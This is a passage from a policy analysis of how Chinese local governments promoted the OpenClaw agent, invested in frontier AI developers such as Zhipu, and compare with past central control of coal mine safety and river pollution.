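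The differences between these drafts are hard to explain by career incentives alone. Officials in Longgang, Wuxi and Changshu were competing for the same developers in the same week, but only Wuxi and Changshu included security measures. Longgang published first and may have had less time to add them. The office responsible for its draft also promotes AI and robotics, which could be another reason it left them out.

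### How large companies benefited

The subsidies were nominally for small companies, but the developers of Chinese models and the cloud companies that host those models also stood to gain from every installation. An OpenClaw agent cannot work without a model, and it sends the model a stream of requests that someone has to pay for.

Longgang made this especially easy for Moonshot. At the conference on 14 March, Moonshot's engineers installed OpenClaw for visitors for free and handed out trial access to Kimi Claw, the company's own version, Nikkei Asia reported. Longgang's draft would also have paid 30 per cent of what local content companies spent on leading Chinese models, up to 1 million yuan a year per company. Like the model vouchers in other cities, this money would have gone to the customer and helped the developer.

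Tencent, Huawei, Z.ai and MiniMax launched their own versions at about the same time. These versions used Chinese models instead of foreign ones and kept data in China or on the user's machine, which addressed many of Beijing's concerns about data security. Giving an agent control of a computer was still dangerous, and Qihoo 360, a large Chinese cybersecurity company, added a new risk by accidentally including a private encryption key in the installation package of its version, according to OECD's *Chinese AI Security Firm Leaks SSL Private Key in OpenClaw-Based Product* (2026). Attackers could have used the key to intercept users' communications.

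The central warnings may also have helped the large companies, since a business nervous about installing free software from GitHub could buy something similar from a national champion. On the day the guidelines came out, Baidu launched DuMate, a business version with an isolated environment and permission controls. Tencent followed on 2 April with ClawPro, which it advertised as having four layers of security, according to DoNews.

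The districts did not cause the boom. On 6 March, the day before Longgang published its draft, nearly 1,000 people queued outside Tencent's headquarters for help installing OpenClaw. According to HSBC figures that Gordon cites, Chinese models had already overtaken American ones in early February in their share of use among the nine most popular models on OpenRouter, an online marketplace for AI models. MiniMax's shares rose 27.4 per cent in the week of the drafts, but investors were probably reacting to the craze as a whole.

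### What became of the drafts

Longgang took public comments on the draft until 6 April. The draft left its start date blank, and no adopted version seems to be public. There also seems to be no record of payments under it. The district has continued to subsidise AI in other ways, and its 2026 guide for robot projects cites Longgang's general AI measures as the legal basis.

Support for one-person companies (OPCs) lasted better than support for OpenClaw. Guangdong's provincial planners issued an action plan for such companies on 16 March, according to *18 measures to boost OPC!* (2026). Lingang, a development zone in Shanghai, adopted its own measures on 25 March, and the Yangpu District government's *关于支持打造 OPC 超级个体社区的若干措施* (2026) followed on 13 May. Jiangsu, the province that includes Wuxi and Changshu, had issued measures by the end of July, according to the Jiangsu government's *Jiangsu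 Issues Measures to Support AI OPC Innovation and Development* (2026).

Beijing's city government did not take part in the first round of subsidies but later proposed its own. Under its draft measures for the city's eastern sub-centre, *关于北京城市副中心支持数智创新OPC创新发展的若干措施*, a one-person company could receive up to 300,000 yuan a year in model vouchers and 500,000 in compute vouchers.

These plans can be very similar. Shenzhen's citywide plan, which EyeShenzhen (2026) summarised on the day of MIIT's first warning, aimed for more than ten communities of one-person companies, 1,000 fast-growing start-ups and 10,000 AI professionals and entrepreneurs by the end of 2027. Lingang, a single zone, set nearly the same three targets for 2028. It also counts companies with up to ten employees as one-person companies, which should make the target easier to reach.

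The Qianhai Authority's *前海OPC社区配套支持措施* still names OpenClaw, offering one-person companies up to three months' free use of a platform that includes it. But local officials may have decided it was unwise to tie a three-year subsidy to one foreign-made program, either because of the warnings or because its popularity was fading. Capelouto (2026) reports in *OpenClaw agent hype dies down in China* that by September the United States had more copies of OpenClaw running than China. China Policy had reported the opposite in March.

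### Central rules on agents

The CAC, the NDRC and MIIT issued China's first national policy on AI agents on 8 May 2026, two months after Longgang's draft. According to *China's first policy framework for AI agents* (2026), the three agencies distinguish agents from chatbots because agents have long-term memory, use tools and work across several programs. The policy encourages the development of agents and calls for them to be "safe and controllable".

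The May policy's full title refers to both the "standardized application" and the "innovative development" of agents. Chinese ministries generally use "opinions" like this one to give direction to officials, and put enforceable duties and penalties in regulations. A district could therefore cite the policy as a reason to promote agents or to restrain them.

Alfred Wu, an associate professor at the National University of Singapore, had told the news site Domino Theory that he expected a ministerial-level regulation on agents. The May policy comes from that level of government but seems to be weaker than a regulation. The interim measures on generative AI that now govern registration would be closer to what he expected.

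### Defiance or division of labour?

The argument that local governments defied central agencies rests mainly on timing. Nikkei Asia described local governments as scrambling to popularise OpenClaw "despite repeated warnings" from those agencies, and Longgang went ahead with its conference after the most serious warnings. Free installation events also attract the people least able to follow security advice. Children and retirees came to Tencent's session in Shenzhen, and probably few of them knew how to isolate an agent from the rest of a computer.

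Still, none of the districts appears to have waived a central rule. The warnings were about using OpenClaw safely, and the reported restriction covered state firms and agencies. Longgang was subsidising private companies, which remained free to install it. The district also had instructions to follow, since Shenzhen's plan named it as one of four districts that would start building communities for one-person companies. Its draft cites both that plan and the national AI Plus programme.

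Futian, another district of Shenzhen, came closer to a conflict. On the weekend of Longgang's draft, its government launched "digital employees" based on an adapted version of OpenClaw. They check documents for health permits and analyse residents' complaints, according to China Daily's *AI assists smart governance in Futian* (2026). A few days later, Bloomberg reported the warning to government agencies. The developer's chief scientist said the system ran inside the government's network and used its existing cloud security, so the warning may not have applied to it. If it did, Futian's officials were not hiding the system, because China Daily praised its efficiency two days after Bloomberg's report.

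Several analysts think that the centre allowed all this. Lu Xu, who studies Chinese law at Lancaster University, told Domino Theory that Beijing sets the direction and the limits while local governments try things out and compete with their neighbours. China Policy similarly wrote that the authorities appeared to be "tacitly allowing local experimentation". A state-backed supercomputing platform was even giving each OpenClaw user 10 million free tokens, the units of text that models process. (At the platform's later discounted price, that gift was worth one yuan.)

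These analysts are probably right that Beijing tolerated the subsidies. It could easily have stopped them, since Longgang's measures were only a draft and the ministries reportedly froze robotaxi permits nationwide a few weeks later. But that doesn't mean Beijing planned them. China Policy also noted that the centre had no unified policy on OpenClaw in March. Agencies may each have been doing their usual jobs, with security officials issuing warnings and industrial officials looking for growth. Local governments could then choose which agencies to listen to without disobeying anyone, as fragmented authoritarianism would predict.

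An official from an eastern province gave Nikkei Asia a less strategic explanation. Her city was preparing its own OpenClaw policies even though, in her view, the province had little foundation for an AI industry. She said officials had to keep bringing up AI or they might "appear to lag behind". Her government had pushed DeepSeek just as hard the previous year, but now mostly used a ByteDance model. Her account sounds more like the promotion tournament than a carefully designed experiment, because she described nobody collecting results that Beijing could learn from.

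A real division of labour would also need someone to check that users follow the security advice. Qiheng Chen of the Asia Society told Domino Theory that Chinese regulators are stricter with large AI companies than with start-ups, on the theory that if the big platforms comply, nobody has to worry about "the small potatoes". This approach could work for people who use Tencent's or Baidu's version, because the company can set safe defaults for all of them. It works much less well for founders who download the original from GitHub and connect it to customers' data, and they were the people Longgang most wanted to attract.

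## Local governments as hosts and shareholders of frontier developers

An agent like OpenClaw is only as capable as its underlying model, so severe risks depend largely on the companies that train the most advanced models. In China these include DeepSeek in Hangzhou, Moonshot and Zhipu (also called Z.ai) in Beijing, and MiniMax in Shanghai. All four bring prestige to their home cities, and several local governments own shares in Zhipu. A government that owns part of a developer can lose money if a safety rule delays a model, so its officials may have a reason to be lenient.

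### Who owns the four developers

Zhipu's ownership is the best documented because the company published a prospectus before it listed in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026. Much of its local government money arrived in the 14 months before the listing. In March 2025 it raised more than 1 billion yuan from investors that included state companies of Hangzhou and the city's Shangcheng district, according to Caixin's *China's Zhipu AI Secures $140 Million Investment From Shanghai State Funds* (2025). This was the first time Hangzhou's state funds had invested in a developer of large AI models (zhangxinyue, *Zhipu AI Secures Over US$ 138 Million in Strategic Funding*, 2025). Less than a month later, Zhuhai's state-owned Huafa Group announced a 500 million yuan investment, according to Caixin's *Chinese Startup Zhipu AI Raises $207 Million Funding* (2025). Chengdu's high-tech zone and Shanghai's Pudong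 district also invested.

The table lists the local governments behind these funds. The shareholdings come from Zhipu's prospectus, and some of the amounts are the number of shares each fund bought multiplied by the share price in that round.

| Local government | Invested (million yuan) | Share of Zhipu after listing |
|---|---|---|
| Wuqing district, Tianjin | 950 | 3.6% |
| Haidian district, Beijing | 500 | 1.9% |
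| Zhuhai | 500 | 1.9% |
| Pudong district, Shanghai | 500 | 1.9% |
| Beijing (city) | 400 | 1.8% |
| Hangzhou (city) | 350 | 1.3% |
| Daxing district, Beijing | 300 | 1.1% |
| Chengdu high-tech zone | 300 | 1.1% |
| Shangcheng district, Hangzhou | 100 | 0.4% |

These funds supplied about 3.9 billion of the 8.4 billion yuan that Zhipu raised before listing. They got only about 15 per cent of the company for nearly half the money, because they invested late, when the shares were expensive. DealStreetAsia's *Zhipu AI raises $140m from Shanghai state funds ahead of IPO* put the local state money at 3 billion yuan for the first seven months of 2025, but the prospectus supports a figure closer to 2 billion.

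Even 15 per cent overstates local control, because private firms manage both the Tianjin fund and the fund through which Pudong invested. Wuqing's state companies also supplied only about two-thirds of the Tianjin fund's money. Zhipu's founders and their allied entities held almost 37 per cent of the votes in early 2025, according to Yicai Global's *China's Zhipu AI Takes First Step Toward IPO With Pre-Listing Tutoring*, and still had about 30 per cent after the listing.

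MiniMax, by contrast, began in 2021 as a Cayman Islands company, and its founder, Yan Junjie, owned 98.5 per cent, according to a listing document published by HKEX, the Hong Kong exchange. Elsewhere in its listing papers, MiniMax names Yan and the entities he controls as its controlling shareholders. Yicai Global's *China's MiniMax to Become Fastest AI Firm to Go Public* calls outside investors the controlling shareholders, apparently by mistake, but its figures show that the large outside shareholders were companies: Alibaba with 13.7 per cent, the games developer miHoYo with 6.4 and Tencent with 2.6. A Shanghai state fund could hold a smaller stake.

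There seems to be no comparable document for DeepSeek or Moonshot. Hangzhou supported DeepSeek before March 2025, but that support cannot have included buying shares if Zhipu was the first large-model developer the city's state funds invested in. Of the four developers, then, only Zhipu is clearly part-owned by local governments.

### How a small stake can carry influence

Cheng and Lim studied 15 companies that the science ministry had named AI national champions. None of the four developers was among them. State ownership of the 15 averaged 6.17 per cent, and ten had no state shareholding. Cheng and Lim argue that the state can still influence a company through board seats and shares with special rights.

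In their example of Ping An, a financial group, Shenzhen's state investment company owned 5.29 per cent, and its chairman sat on Ping An's board and on the committee that advises on strategy and major investments. Ping An reported that it had adopted all of the committee's opinions and suggestions in 2024. That suggests the committee had influence but does not show what the city's representative asked for or whether anyone disagreed with him.

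Shares with special rights can give an investor more power than the size of its stake suggests. A "golden share" is often a stake of only 1 per cent, but it can carry a veto over investments or executive appointments. The best-known golden shares in Chinese technology companies strengthen a central regulator rather than a city, because they belong to a fund that the CAC controls. The fund has bought into subsidiaries of Alibaba and Tencent.

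Zhipu's early investors also had special rights, including the rights to receive information, to nominate directors and to be repaid first if the company failed. They approved the company's annual budget too, so they could in principle have objected to spending on safety tests or insisted on more of it. Legend Capital, a private investment firm, nominated a director, but it is unclear whether any local fund did.

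Most of these rights ended when Zhipu listed. Since then, each local fund has had roughly the same formal powers as any other shareholder of its size, and no fund in the table owns as much as 4 per cent. The nine governments could still try to act together, but they compete for the same companies. Their informal influence probably matters more, because a developer may want land, computing subsidies or public contracts from a city long after the city's special rights have lapsed.

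### What a locality has to protect

The local funds have a good deal of money at risk. Zhuhai's 500 million yuan of shares were worth about 870 million at the price Zhipu charged new investors in January 2026. Chinese law barred existing shareholders from selling for 12 months after the listing, so none of the funds could sell during 2026. If regulators had stopped Zhipu from releasing a major model that year, the funds could not have sold their shares to avoid any fall in the price.

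Registration with the CAC also affects what a developer is worth. In its prospectus, Zhipu said its valuation had risen from about 7.2 billion yuan after one funding round to 12 billion before the next mainly because of its chatbot, which it described as one of the first in China to complete registration. Shareholders therefore gain if a product registers quickly and would lose if it failed to register.

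Selling may remain difficult after the 12 months. Zhuhai's fund converted only about 30 per cent of its holding into shares that can trade in Hong Kong. In June 2026 Zhipu (legally Knowledge Atlas Technology) proposed to issue shares in Shanghai as well, which would probably make it easier for local funds to sell the rest. The plan needs approval from the China Securities Regulatory Commission, a central body, so local shareholders have a reason to keep Zhipu on good terms with the central government.

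Tax is a weaker motive for now. Zhipu lost about $408 million in 2024 on revenue of $43 million, and a company with such losses pays little or no tax on profits. Its employees pay income tax, and a city may hope to collect much more tax later, but a developer at this stage costs local governments more than it brings in.

Localities also want some of the company's business. Zhipu set up a subsidiary in Tianjin in October 2024 with registered capital of 950 million yuan, the same amount that the Tianjin fund had invested by the end of that year. It also has subsidiaries in Hangzhou, Zhuhai, Chengdu and Shanghai, so every city in the table has one. This suggests that the investors expected Zhipu to operate locally, although it may have wanted offices in some of these cities anyway.

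Local officials can take some credit for a famous AI company even if they don't host it or own much of it. The Beijing government's *'Global LLM First–Mover' Goes to Beijing* (2026) treats Zhipu's listing as proof that the city is at the forefront of the global race in large models. Chongchuan, a district of Nantong in Jiangsu province, also celebrated. Its state fund had invested in Zhipu through other fund managers, and the Nantong government (2026) announced the listing alongside the district's plans for AI.

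That credit could turn into embarrassment if the company's model helped someone carry out an attack. But an official who expects to change posts within four years may give little weight to an attack that might never happen.

### Bargaining power over local regulators

Competition among localities can give China's large internet companies bargaining power, because local regulators work for the same governments that are courting the companies. Companies may also exploit poor coordination among the central agencies that supervise them. Chinese internet users have nicknamed Tencent the "sure winner of Nanshan", after its reputation for winning lawsuits in Nanshan, its home district in Shenzhen. The nickname shows that people suspect favouritism, but a company can also win often because it has good lawyers or strong cases.

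Some of this argument also applies to AI developers. The Standard's *US blacklisted Zhipu AI gets fresh funding from Chinese state firm* describes Chinese cities as competing to back promising AI start-ups. Hangzhou invested in Zhipu even though it already hosted DeepSeek, one of Zhipu's main rivals. A developer can also open a new office more easily than a carmaker can move a factory. Personal ties may also help. Cheng and Lim describe companies recruiting retired officials and sponsoring events that make serving officials look good.

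A company that needs money has less bargaining power with a city than one that pays a large share of the city's taxes. Zhipu took billions of yuan from local governments while it was losing almost ten times its revenue, so it could not easily threaten to walk away from all of them. DeepSeek may have more freedom if it does not depend on local investors. Its bargaining power would then come from being famous and hard to replace.

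Local regulators also have little to offer a frontier developer on safety. A robotaxi company needs a city's permission for every district it enters, but a developer can train a model without it. A developer can probably bargain with a city over rent and computing subsidies, but the city can't promise that a model will pass registration, because the national CAC makes the final decision.

Most of Zhipu's local-government shareholders cannot regulate its main business, because the company is based in Beijing and funds from other places hold about two-thirds of the local stake. Zhuhai's officials might want Zhipu to register a model quickly, but they would have to ask colleagues in another province for a favour. They could help more directly if a Zhuhai subsidiary applied through Guangdong's office. The conflict of interest is most direct in Beijing, where the city and its districts own almost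 5 per cent of Zhipu.

### How much safety testing companies publish

Frontier developers in China publish very little about the safety of particular models. The American research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It found published safety results for only 31 of them, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report. Results for just 9 models were available at or before launch, and the firm found no safety disclosure of any kind for 813.

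These figures cover only published tests. Companies could have run others privately, and any public chatbot must undergo content tests before registration. The count also goes back to 2021, when most models were far less capable, and the total of 857 presumably includes many small models and minor variants. The share would be more informative if it covered only each company's most capable models. Even so, nine models in almost six years is very few, and outsiders cannot check unpublished tests.

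The nine developers include all four discussed here, along with Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu and StepFun. They are based in Beijing, Shanghai, Hangzhou and Shenzhen, and their ownership varies widely. If local protection explained the lack of published tests, companies in some cities would probably publish much more than those in others. A breakdown by company would allow a rough check, but low disclosure across the whole group suggests a shared cause, such as national rules or commercial habits.

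### Moonshot's and DeepSeek's own measures

Moonshot has taken at least one step to make a model less dangerous. When it released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026, it said it had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. As a result, the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5 to 81 per cent, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). Moonshot gave up some capability for safety, which a company interested only in test scores would not have done.

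But the reduction was modest, and Kimi's previous version had scored only 33 per cent. Moonshot also released the model's weights, the numbers needed to run or modify it, on 4 November. Anyone with enough computing power can now try to train the missing knowledge back in.

DeepSeek published a broader policy on 3 December 2026. It covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, as described in Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*. DeepSeek sorts each unreleased model into one of three tiers:

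| Tier | Capability in a risk area | Conditions for releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest models with public weights | Pass a safety assessment |
| L2 | Equal to or above those models, but below the frontier | Further risk analysis, safeguards and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the frontier | A sufficient safety margin, written records and approval by the committee |

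DeepSeek promises not to release a model if it judges the risks unacceptable. The company's committee must have at least seven members, drawn from teams such as security, law, policy and product, and may invite outside experts. DeepSeek therefore builds the model, assesses it and decides whether to release it. Yicai Global mentions no role for Hangzhou or a central regulator.

The tiers also depend on what other companies have released. This makes some sense, because a new model adds little danger if people can already download a more dangerous one. But each company's release can reduce the scrutiny that the next one gets. Suppose Kimi K3.1 Pro is the best downloadable model at hacking. A slightly worse DeepSeek model could then fall into the lowest tier for cyberattacks and avoid the committee, even if it could do serious damage.

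It is too early to tell whether DeepSeek will follow the policy when doing so is against its interests. The most useful evidence would be a model that the committee delayed or refused, but the company might keep such a decision private. Meanwhile, outsiders could judge the company's reasoning if it published the written assessment for each L3 model.

### Central control of exports and open release

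The central government became more directly involved in open releases in the autumn of 2026. On 16 October the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed export controls on 23 AI-related technologies, including large language models, AI agents and computing clusters. ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reported that the public could comment until 15 November.

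Under the draft, foreigners could keep using a Chinese model through a website, a phone app or a connection to the developer's servers. The restrictions would apply when a company transferred the model itself, licensed it abroad or installed it on foreign servers. Companies releasing open-source models would receive a licence automatically.

On 22 October an account linked to the state broadcaster said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them overseas. The announcement came less than a week after the ministries published the draft and more than three weeks before the comment period closed. As with the registration of chatbots in 2023, officials may have started a procedure before finishing the rules for it. ChinaTechNews does not mention Moonshot or Zhipu as having registered, but either may still have done so.

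No local government appears in this account of the procedure. Whether to publish its model weights may be a developer's most important safety decision, and the central government has now claimed a say in it. Hangzhou's pride in DeepSeek would do little to help the company if the Ministry of Commerce refused permission.

The procedure's effect on safety is less clear. The government has cited misuse and the need to keep AI "under human control", but it also wants to stop foreigners from acquiring technology that matters to national security. A model that does no harm to China's strategic position can still help a criminal. An automatic licence also suggests that officials would record open releases without examining them closely.

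### No documented case of shielding

There seems to be no documented case of a local government shielding DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu or MiniMax from a central safety rule. Cheng and Lim's examples of lax local oversight concern driverless taxis and delivery drones. They make it plausible that a city would protect a valued AI company, but they are not evidence that any city has protected a frontier developer.

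Shielding, like lobbying over registration, might leave no public trace, and a shareholder can present a request for leniency as ordinary concern for its investment. The lack of a known case is therefore only moderate evidence that local protection is rare.

Still, the developers have complied with central requirements better than one would expect if local protection were widespread. Zhipu registered its chatbot early and advertised this to investors. DeepSeek and MiniMax completed the new registration while the export controls were still a draft. A company that could rely on its city to keep regulators away would have had less reason to register so early.

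### Little to be shielded from

A simpler explanation for the developers' thin safety record is that central policy requires little of them on severe risks. The CAC's registration tests focus on a chatbot's output, and no comparable rule seems to require a developer to test whether its model could help someone build a biological weapon, or to publish the results. The companies have mostly met the centre's requirements but have been much less consistent about voluntary measures.

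This explanation fits the evidence better than local protection does, because nobody has ordered a test that a city would need to protect a company from. It accounts for the low rate of publication among companies in different cities and with different owners. It also explains why Moonshot and DeepSeek could choose such different safety measures, since neither had to meet a common national standard.

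The two explanations could still be connected, because local governments that own shares in developers have a reason to lobby against costly national rules. Nine local governments have a stake in Zhipu alone. But there is no evidence that local shareholders have lobbied this way, and central bodies have similar reasons to avoid such rules. China's national pension fund supplied about 98 per cent of the money in a fund that owned 1.5 per cent of Zhipu after the listing. National ministries also want Chinese models to compete with American ones, so they might have chosen light rules even without local pressure.

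Binding tests for dangerous capabilities would let researchers separate the two explanations. Zhipu and Moonshot are both based in Beijing and deal with the same provincial cyberspace office, but only Zhipu is known to have the city as a shareholder. If the office let Zhipu submit late or incomplete tests but held Moonshot to the rules, the shareholding would be a likely reason. The local funds can start selling their tradable shares on 8 January 2027. If the city sold its stake, researchers could check whether officials became stricter with Zhipu afterwards.

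## Mine safety and water pollution, where the effect has been measured

Economists studying coal mining and river pollution in China have compared similar companies that face the same central rule under different local incentives. They found that local incentives sometimes badly weakened central rules, and that Beijing could make officials stricter by changing what it measured. No AI case so far allows such a comparison, whereas in mining and river pollution the central rules are older and researchers can count the harm.

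### Coal mines under provincial control

In March 1998 the central government handed China's 94 "key state" coal mines to the provinces, along with the job of inspecting them. The mines were losing money, and Beijing hoped the provinces would run them more profitably. The provinces also began to receive the mines' taxes. In February 2001 a new national agency took over the inspections, but the provinces continued to manage the mines.

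Jia and Nie (2011), in *Decentralization, Collusion and Coalmine Deaths*, used these two changes to study mine safety in 22 provinces from 1995 to 2005. The mines averaged about 2.5 deaths per million tonnes of coal over the period. The rate was about 1.0 to 1.3 deaths higher while the provinces inspected the mines, and higher production did not explain the increase.

Every province went through the reform at the same time, so something else that happened in 1998 could have caused this rise. Jia and Nie therefore also compared provinces by whether the vice-governor responsible for safety was born there, tracing the careers of all 71 people who held the post. They assumed that a native vice-governor would find it easier to make corrupt deals with mine managers, since such deals depend on trust. During the years of provincial inspection, the death rate was about twice as high in provinces with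 a native vice-governor as in other provinces.

One extreme figure, from Zhejiang in 1998, inflates this result. Without it, having a native vice-governor was still associated with 2.0 to 3.6 more deaths per million tonnes in each year from 1998 to 2000. There was no clear gap in 1996 or 1997, and the gap almost disappeared in 2001, when the central government took back control of inspections.

The 2001 change is more useful for AI because the provinces kept their financial interest in the mines and lost only control of inspections. In Jia and Nie's analysis of 1998 to 2005 alone, average death rates did not differ significantly between provincial and central inspection, but the extra deaths under native vice-governors were statistically significant. Central inspection seems to have removed the additional danger in those provinces more reliably than it made the average mine safer.

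Jia and Nie observed no bribes, and a vice-governor's birthplace is only a rough stand-in for collusion. However, the pattern also appeared when they followed the same vice-governors over time. The figures here come from their draft. In the published version, *Decentralization, Collusion, and Coal Mine Deaths* (2017), they write more cautiously that decentralisation "is correlated with" more deaths.

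Their draft also contains a simple model of an official deciding whether to let a mine use a cheap but dangerous method. If he allows it, he gains tax revenue and a bribe. His expected loss is *p × m × R*, where *p* is the chance of an accident, *m* is the chance that the central government finds out about it, and *R* is what he would lose if it did. Suppose the chance of an accident is one in ten, the central government would discover half of such accidents, and the official values his future career at 10 million yuan. His expected loss is 500,000 yuan, so the deal is worthwhile to him if he gains more than that. Provinces with more newspapers per person had fewer deaths, as the model predicts if journalists raise *m*, but this result weakened when the study allowed for different trends in each province.

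### Death ceilings

In 2004 the central government gave each province "death ceilings", annual limits on accidental deaths. Exceeding them could harm officials' chances of promotion. In *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government* (2017), Raymond Fisman and Yongxiang Wang compared the deaths that provinces reported with their ceilings.

Fisman and Wang found a sharp break at the ceiling in every category of accident, with far fewer results just above it than just below. If the reports were honest, the numbers on each side should have been roughly equal. Some provinces may have stayed under the limit by closing mines late in the year, but officials can rarely control accidental deaths that precisely, so the break suggests that they were manipulating the figures.

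The ceilings may still have saved lives. Reported deaths fell more in provinces that gave city officials similar incentives. Part of that fall could also come from false reporting, because the incentives gave those officials the same reason to hide deaths.

### Factories on either side of a monitoring station

River pollution allows a better test, because sensors can measure it without relying on officials' reports. In 2003 the central government set water-quality targets for its monitoring stations and began linking the readings to officials' promotions. A station detects discharge from a factory just upstream but not from one just downstream. The two factories may be in the same county and do equal damage, so an official who wants a clean river should treat them alike, but cleaning up only the upstream factory is enough to get a good reading.

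*Watering Down Environmental Regulation in China*, by He, Wang and Zhang, compared factories near 161 water-monitoring stations between 2000 and 2007. Polluting factories immediately upstream of a station discharged 52 to 57 per cent less organic pollution, measured as chemical oxygen demand (COD), than those immediately downstream. The upstream factories were also at least 24 per cent less productive, mainly because they had spent heavily on cleaner processes and treatment equipment that did not increase their output.

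The productivity gap is hard to explain in any other way. It was close to zero from 2000 to 2002 and appeared in 2003, when the readings began to affect officials' careers. It did not exist in industries that pollute little, and it disappeared beyond about five kilometres from a station, where pollution disperses before reaching it. Upstream factories paid more in discharge fees than downstream ones, although they discharged less. The government had chosen the station sites mainly for hydrological reasons, before the readings mattered politically.

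The productivity gap also depended on promotion incentives. By an unwritten rule, city leaders lose their chance of promotion at 57. The gap was large where the city's Party secretary was young enough to be promoted, and small and statistically insignificant where he was too old. This supports the promotion tournament theory, but in this case ambition made officials enforce a central rule more strictly, at least where Beijing was measuring.

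The gap may exist because officials were unusually strict upstream, so it does not prove that they let downstream factories break the law. At least part of the effort was genuine, since China's industrial COD discharges fell by 27.6 per cent between 2000 and 2007 and the average water reading improved.

Enforcement still had important gaps. The monitoring had no significant effect on the productivity of state-owned companies, possibly because they had more bargaining power over local officials, although the sample contained few of them. In *The Consequences of Spatially Differentiated Water Pollution Regulation in China*, Chen, Kahn and colleagues (2016) found that stricter rules in some places along the Yangtze pushed polluting activity upstream. They add that officials had little reason to reduce other, more harmful pollutants because the regulation focused on COD.

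A target for one pollutant can sometimes reduce others too. A study by He and colleagues found signs that upstream factories also discharged less ammonia nitrogen per unit of output, though nearly half the factories did not report it. Some of the equipment the factories had installed to reduce COD probably removed ammonia nitrogen as well.

### What happened after inspectors left

In 2016 and 2017 Beijing also sent its own teams to the provinces in turn to inspect their environmental record, and the results affected officials' evaluations and promotions. Zhou, Feng and Chen (2021), in *Deterrent Effect of Central Environmental Supervision System*, matched the visits with daily air-quality data. Fine-particle pollution fell by 19.34 per cent in the inspected cities when a team arrived and rose by 18.13 per cent when it left. If the rise is measured from the lower level, about three-quarters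 of the improvement disappeared.

Nearby cities in the same province also became 5.92 per cent cleaner during the visits, even though the teams were not inspecting them. Nearby cities across the provincial border showed no significant change. Officials in the same province may have worried that they would be inspected next.

Karplus and Wu (2020), in *Crackdowns in Hierarchies*, tested this more directly by measuring sulphur dioxide at coal power plants instead of pollution in city air, which also depends on the weather. The inspection teams visited cities in rotation, so those still awaiting inspection could serve as a comparison. Sulphur dioxide fell by 25 to 27 per cent during the month-long inspections and rose again afterwards. It rose sooner at plants that answered to the central government than at those that answered to the city, so local protection cannot fully explain the rebound.

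Feng, Cheng and colleagues (2023) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Campaign-style governance of air pollution in China*. They found that the first round of inspections had a lasting effect, though mainly on sulphur dioxide and larger particles. Large power plants improved only temporarily, but both findings could be right if cities permanently closed some small polluters.

The river stations probably had a more lasting effect because they stayed in place. A power plant can run its filters properly for a month and then stop, but a factory just upstream of a permanent station has a reason to buy new equipment. He and colleagues found that the difference in capital between upstream and downstream factories was larger in 2008–12 than before.

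### The Liushenyu explosion

On 22 May 2026, a gas explosion killed 82 workers at the Liushenyu coal mine in Shanxi province. The central government's National Mine Safety Administration had put the mine on a list of disaster-prone mines in 2024, according to ABC News' *China investigates mine-safety official for corruption after deadly gas explosion* (2026).

The mine's managers had hidden much of what was happening underground. Caixin Global's *Deadly Mine Blast Exposes Hidden Operations in China's Coal Sector* (2026) describes illegal work areas that the mine sealed off during inspections and concealed with separate sets of drawings and monitoring systems. Chen and Woo reported for Reuters that the mine also used fake doors made of wire mesh and plastic sacks, sprayed with mortar to look like rock. An expert told China Daily (2026) that problems are scariest when they cannot be discovered.

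The State Council's investigation team promised to establish the responsibility of local authorities and regulators as well as the company, according to Xinhua's *State Council vows to thoroughly, uncompromisingly probe coal mine explosion* (2026). Zhang's *In China’s coal country, party chief called to account* (2026) reports that by early June the authorities were investigating the county's Party chief, who had inspected the mine a few months before the explosion.

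In July the Party's discipline commission announced a corruption investigation into Hu Haijun, the head of the national mine agency's bureau in Shanxi. The notice gave no details, so it is unclear whether the suspected violations involved Liushenyu. If the suspicions are correct, central control of inspectors does not by itself prevent corruption.

### When central control worked

Beijing controlled local officials best when someone outside local control measured the harm, the result counted in the officials' evaluations, and a bad result damaged their careers. The river stations met all these conditions for upstream factories. Between 1998 and 2001 the coal mines had no independent inspectors. The death ceilings set a target and penalized officials who missed it, but those officials could influence the figures. The environmental inspections used outside teams and had consequences for officials,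 but each visit lasted only about a month.

None of the studies varied these conditions one at a time, so it is hard to say which matters most. The best evidence is for independent monitoring. At some river stations technicians tested the water, while others tested it automatically and sent the data straight to Beijing. The productivity gap was significantly larger around the automatic stations, which suggests that officials elsewhere had sometimes changed the readings instead of cleaning the water. The comparison is imperfect because the government first automated stations along large rivers and lakes, where conditions may have differed in other ways.

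AI policy meets these conditions to very different degrees:

| Condition | Political content in chatbots | Driverless taxis | Severe risks from frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable harm | Anyone can check a public chatbot's answers | Crashes and blocked roads are easy to see | Tests cover some dangerous abilities, but not actual harm |
| Target for local officials | No published target, but mistakes are politically risky | Cities advertise road length and fleet size; no known safety target | None known |
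| Independent monitoring | The national CAC can test models itself | Ministries asked cities to review their own pilots | Researchers test some models, usually after release |
| Penalty for officials | Likely after a serious failure | None known after the Wuhan outage | No specific rule to base one on |

Content control is most like the case of the river stations, so the measured cases give little reason to expect provincial offices to be lax about it. Driverless taxis are more like the coal mines, because a local government gains from the business and also supervises much of it. A safety target based only on visible failures, such as the Wuhan outage, would give officials little reason to look for hidden faults.

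### Measuring the safety of a model

Severe risks from frontier models are the hardest to fit into this scheme. At least 3,598 people died in China's coal mines in 2007, according to Jia and Nie. Accidents were therefore frequent enough to show which provinces were most dangerous. A catastrophe caused by an AI model may be very unlikely in any given year, so a local official could host a reckless developer for a whole term without reporting a death. In Jia and Nie's model, *p* would be tiny from the official's point of view, even if the possible harm were enormous.

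Beijing could set targets for test results instead, but developers could then tune their models to the test, as they could with Guangdong's question bank. As with ammonia nitrogen, a test for one danger would help reduce others only if the same safeguard worked against them too. For example, removing information about making viruses from a model's training data might make the model less useful for several kinds of biological attack, but would do nothing to prevent a cyberattack.

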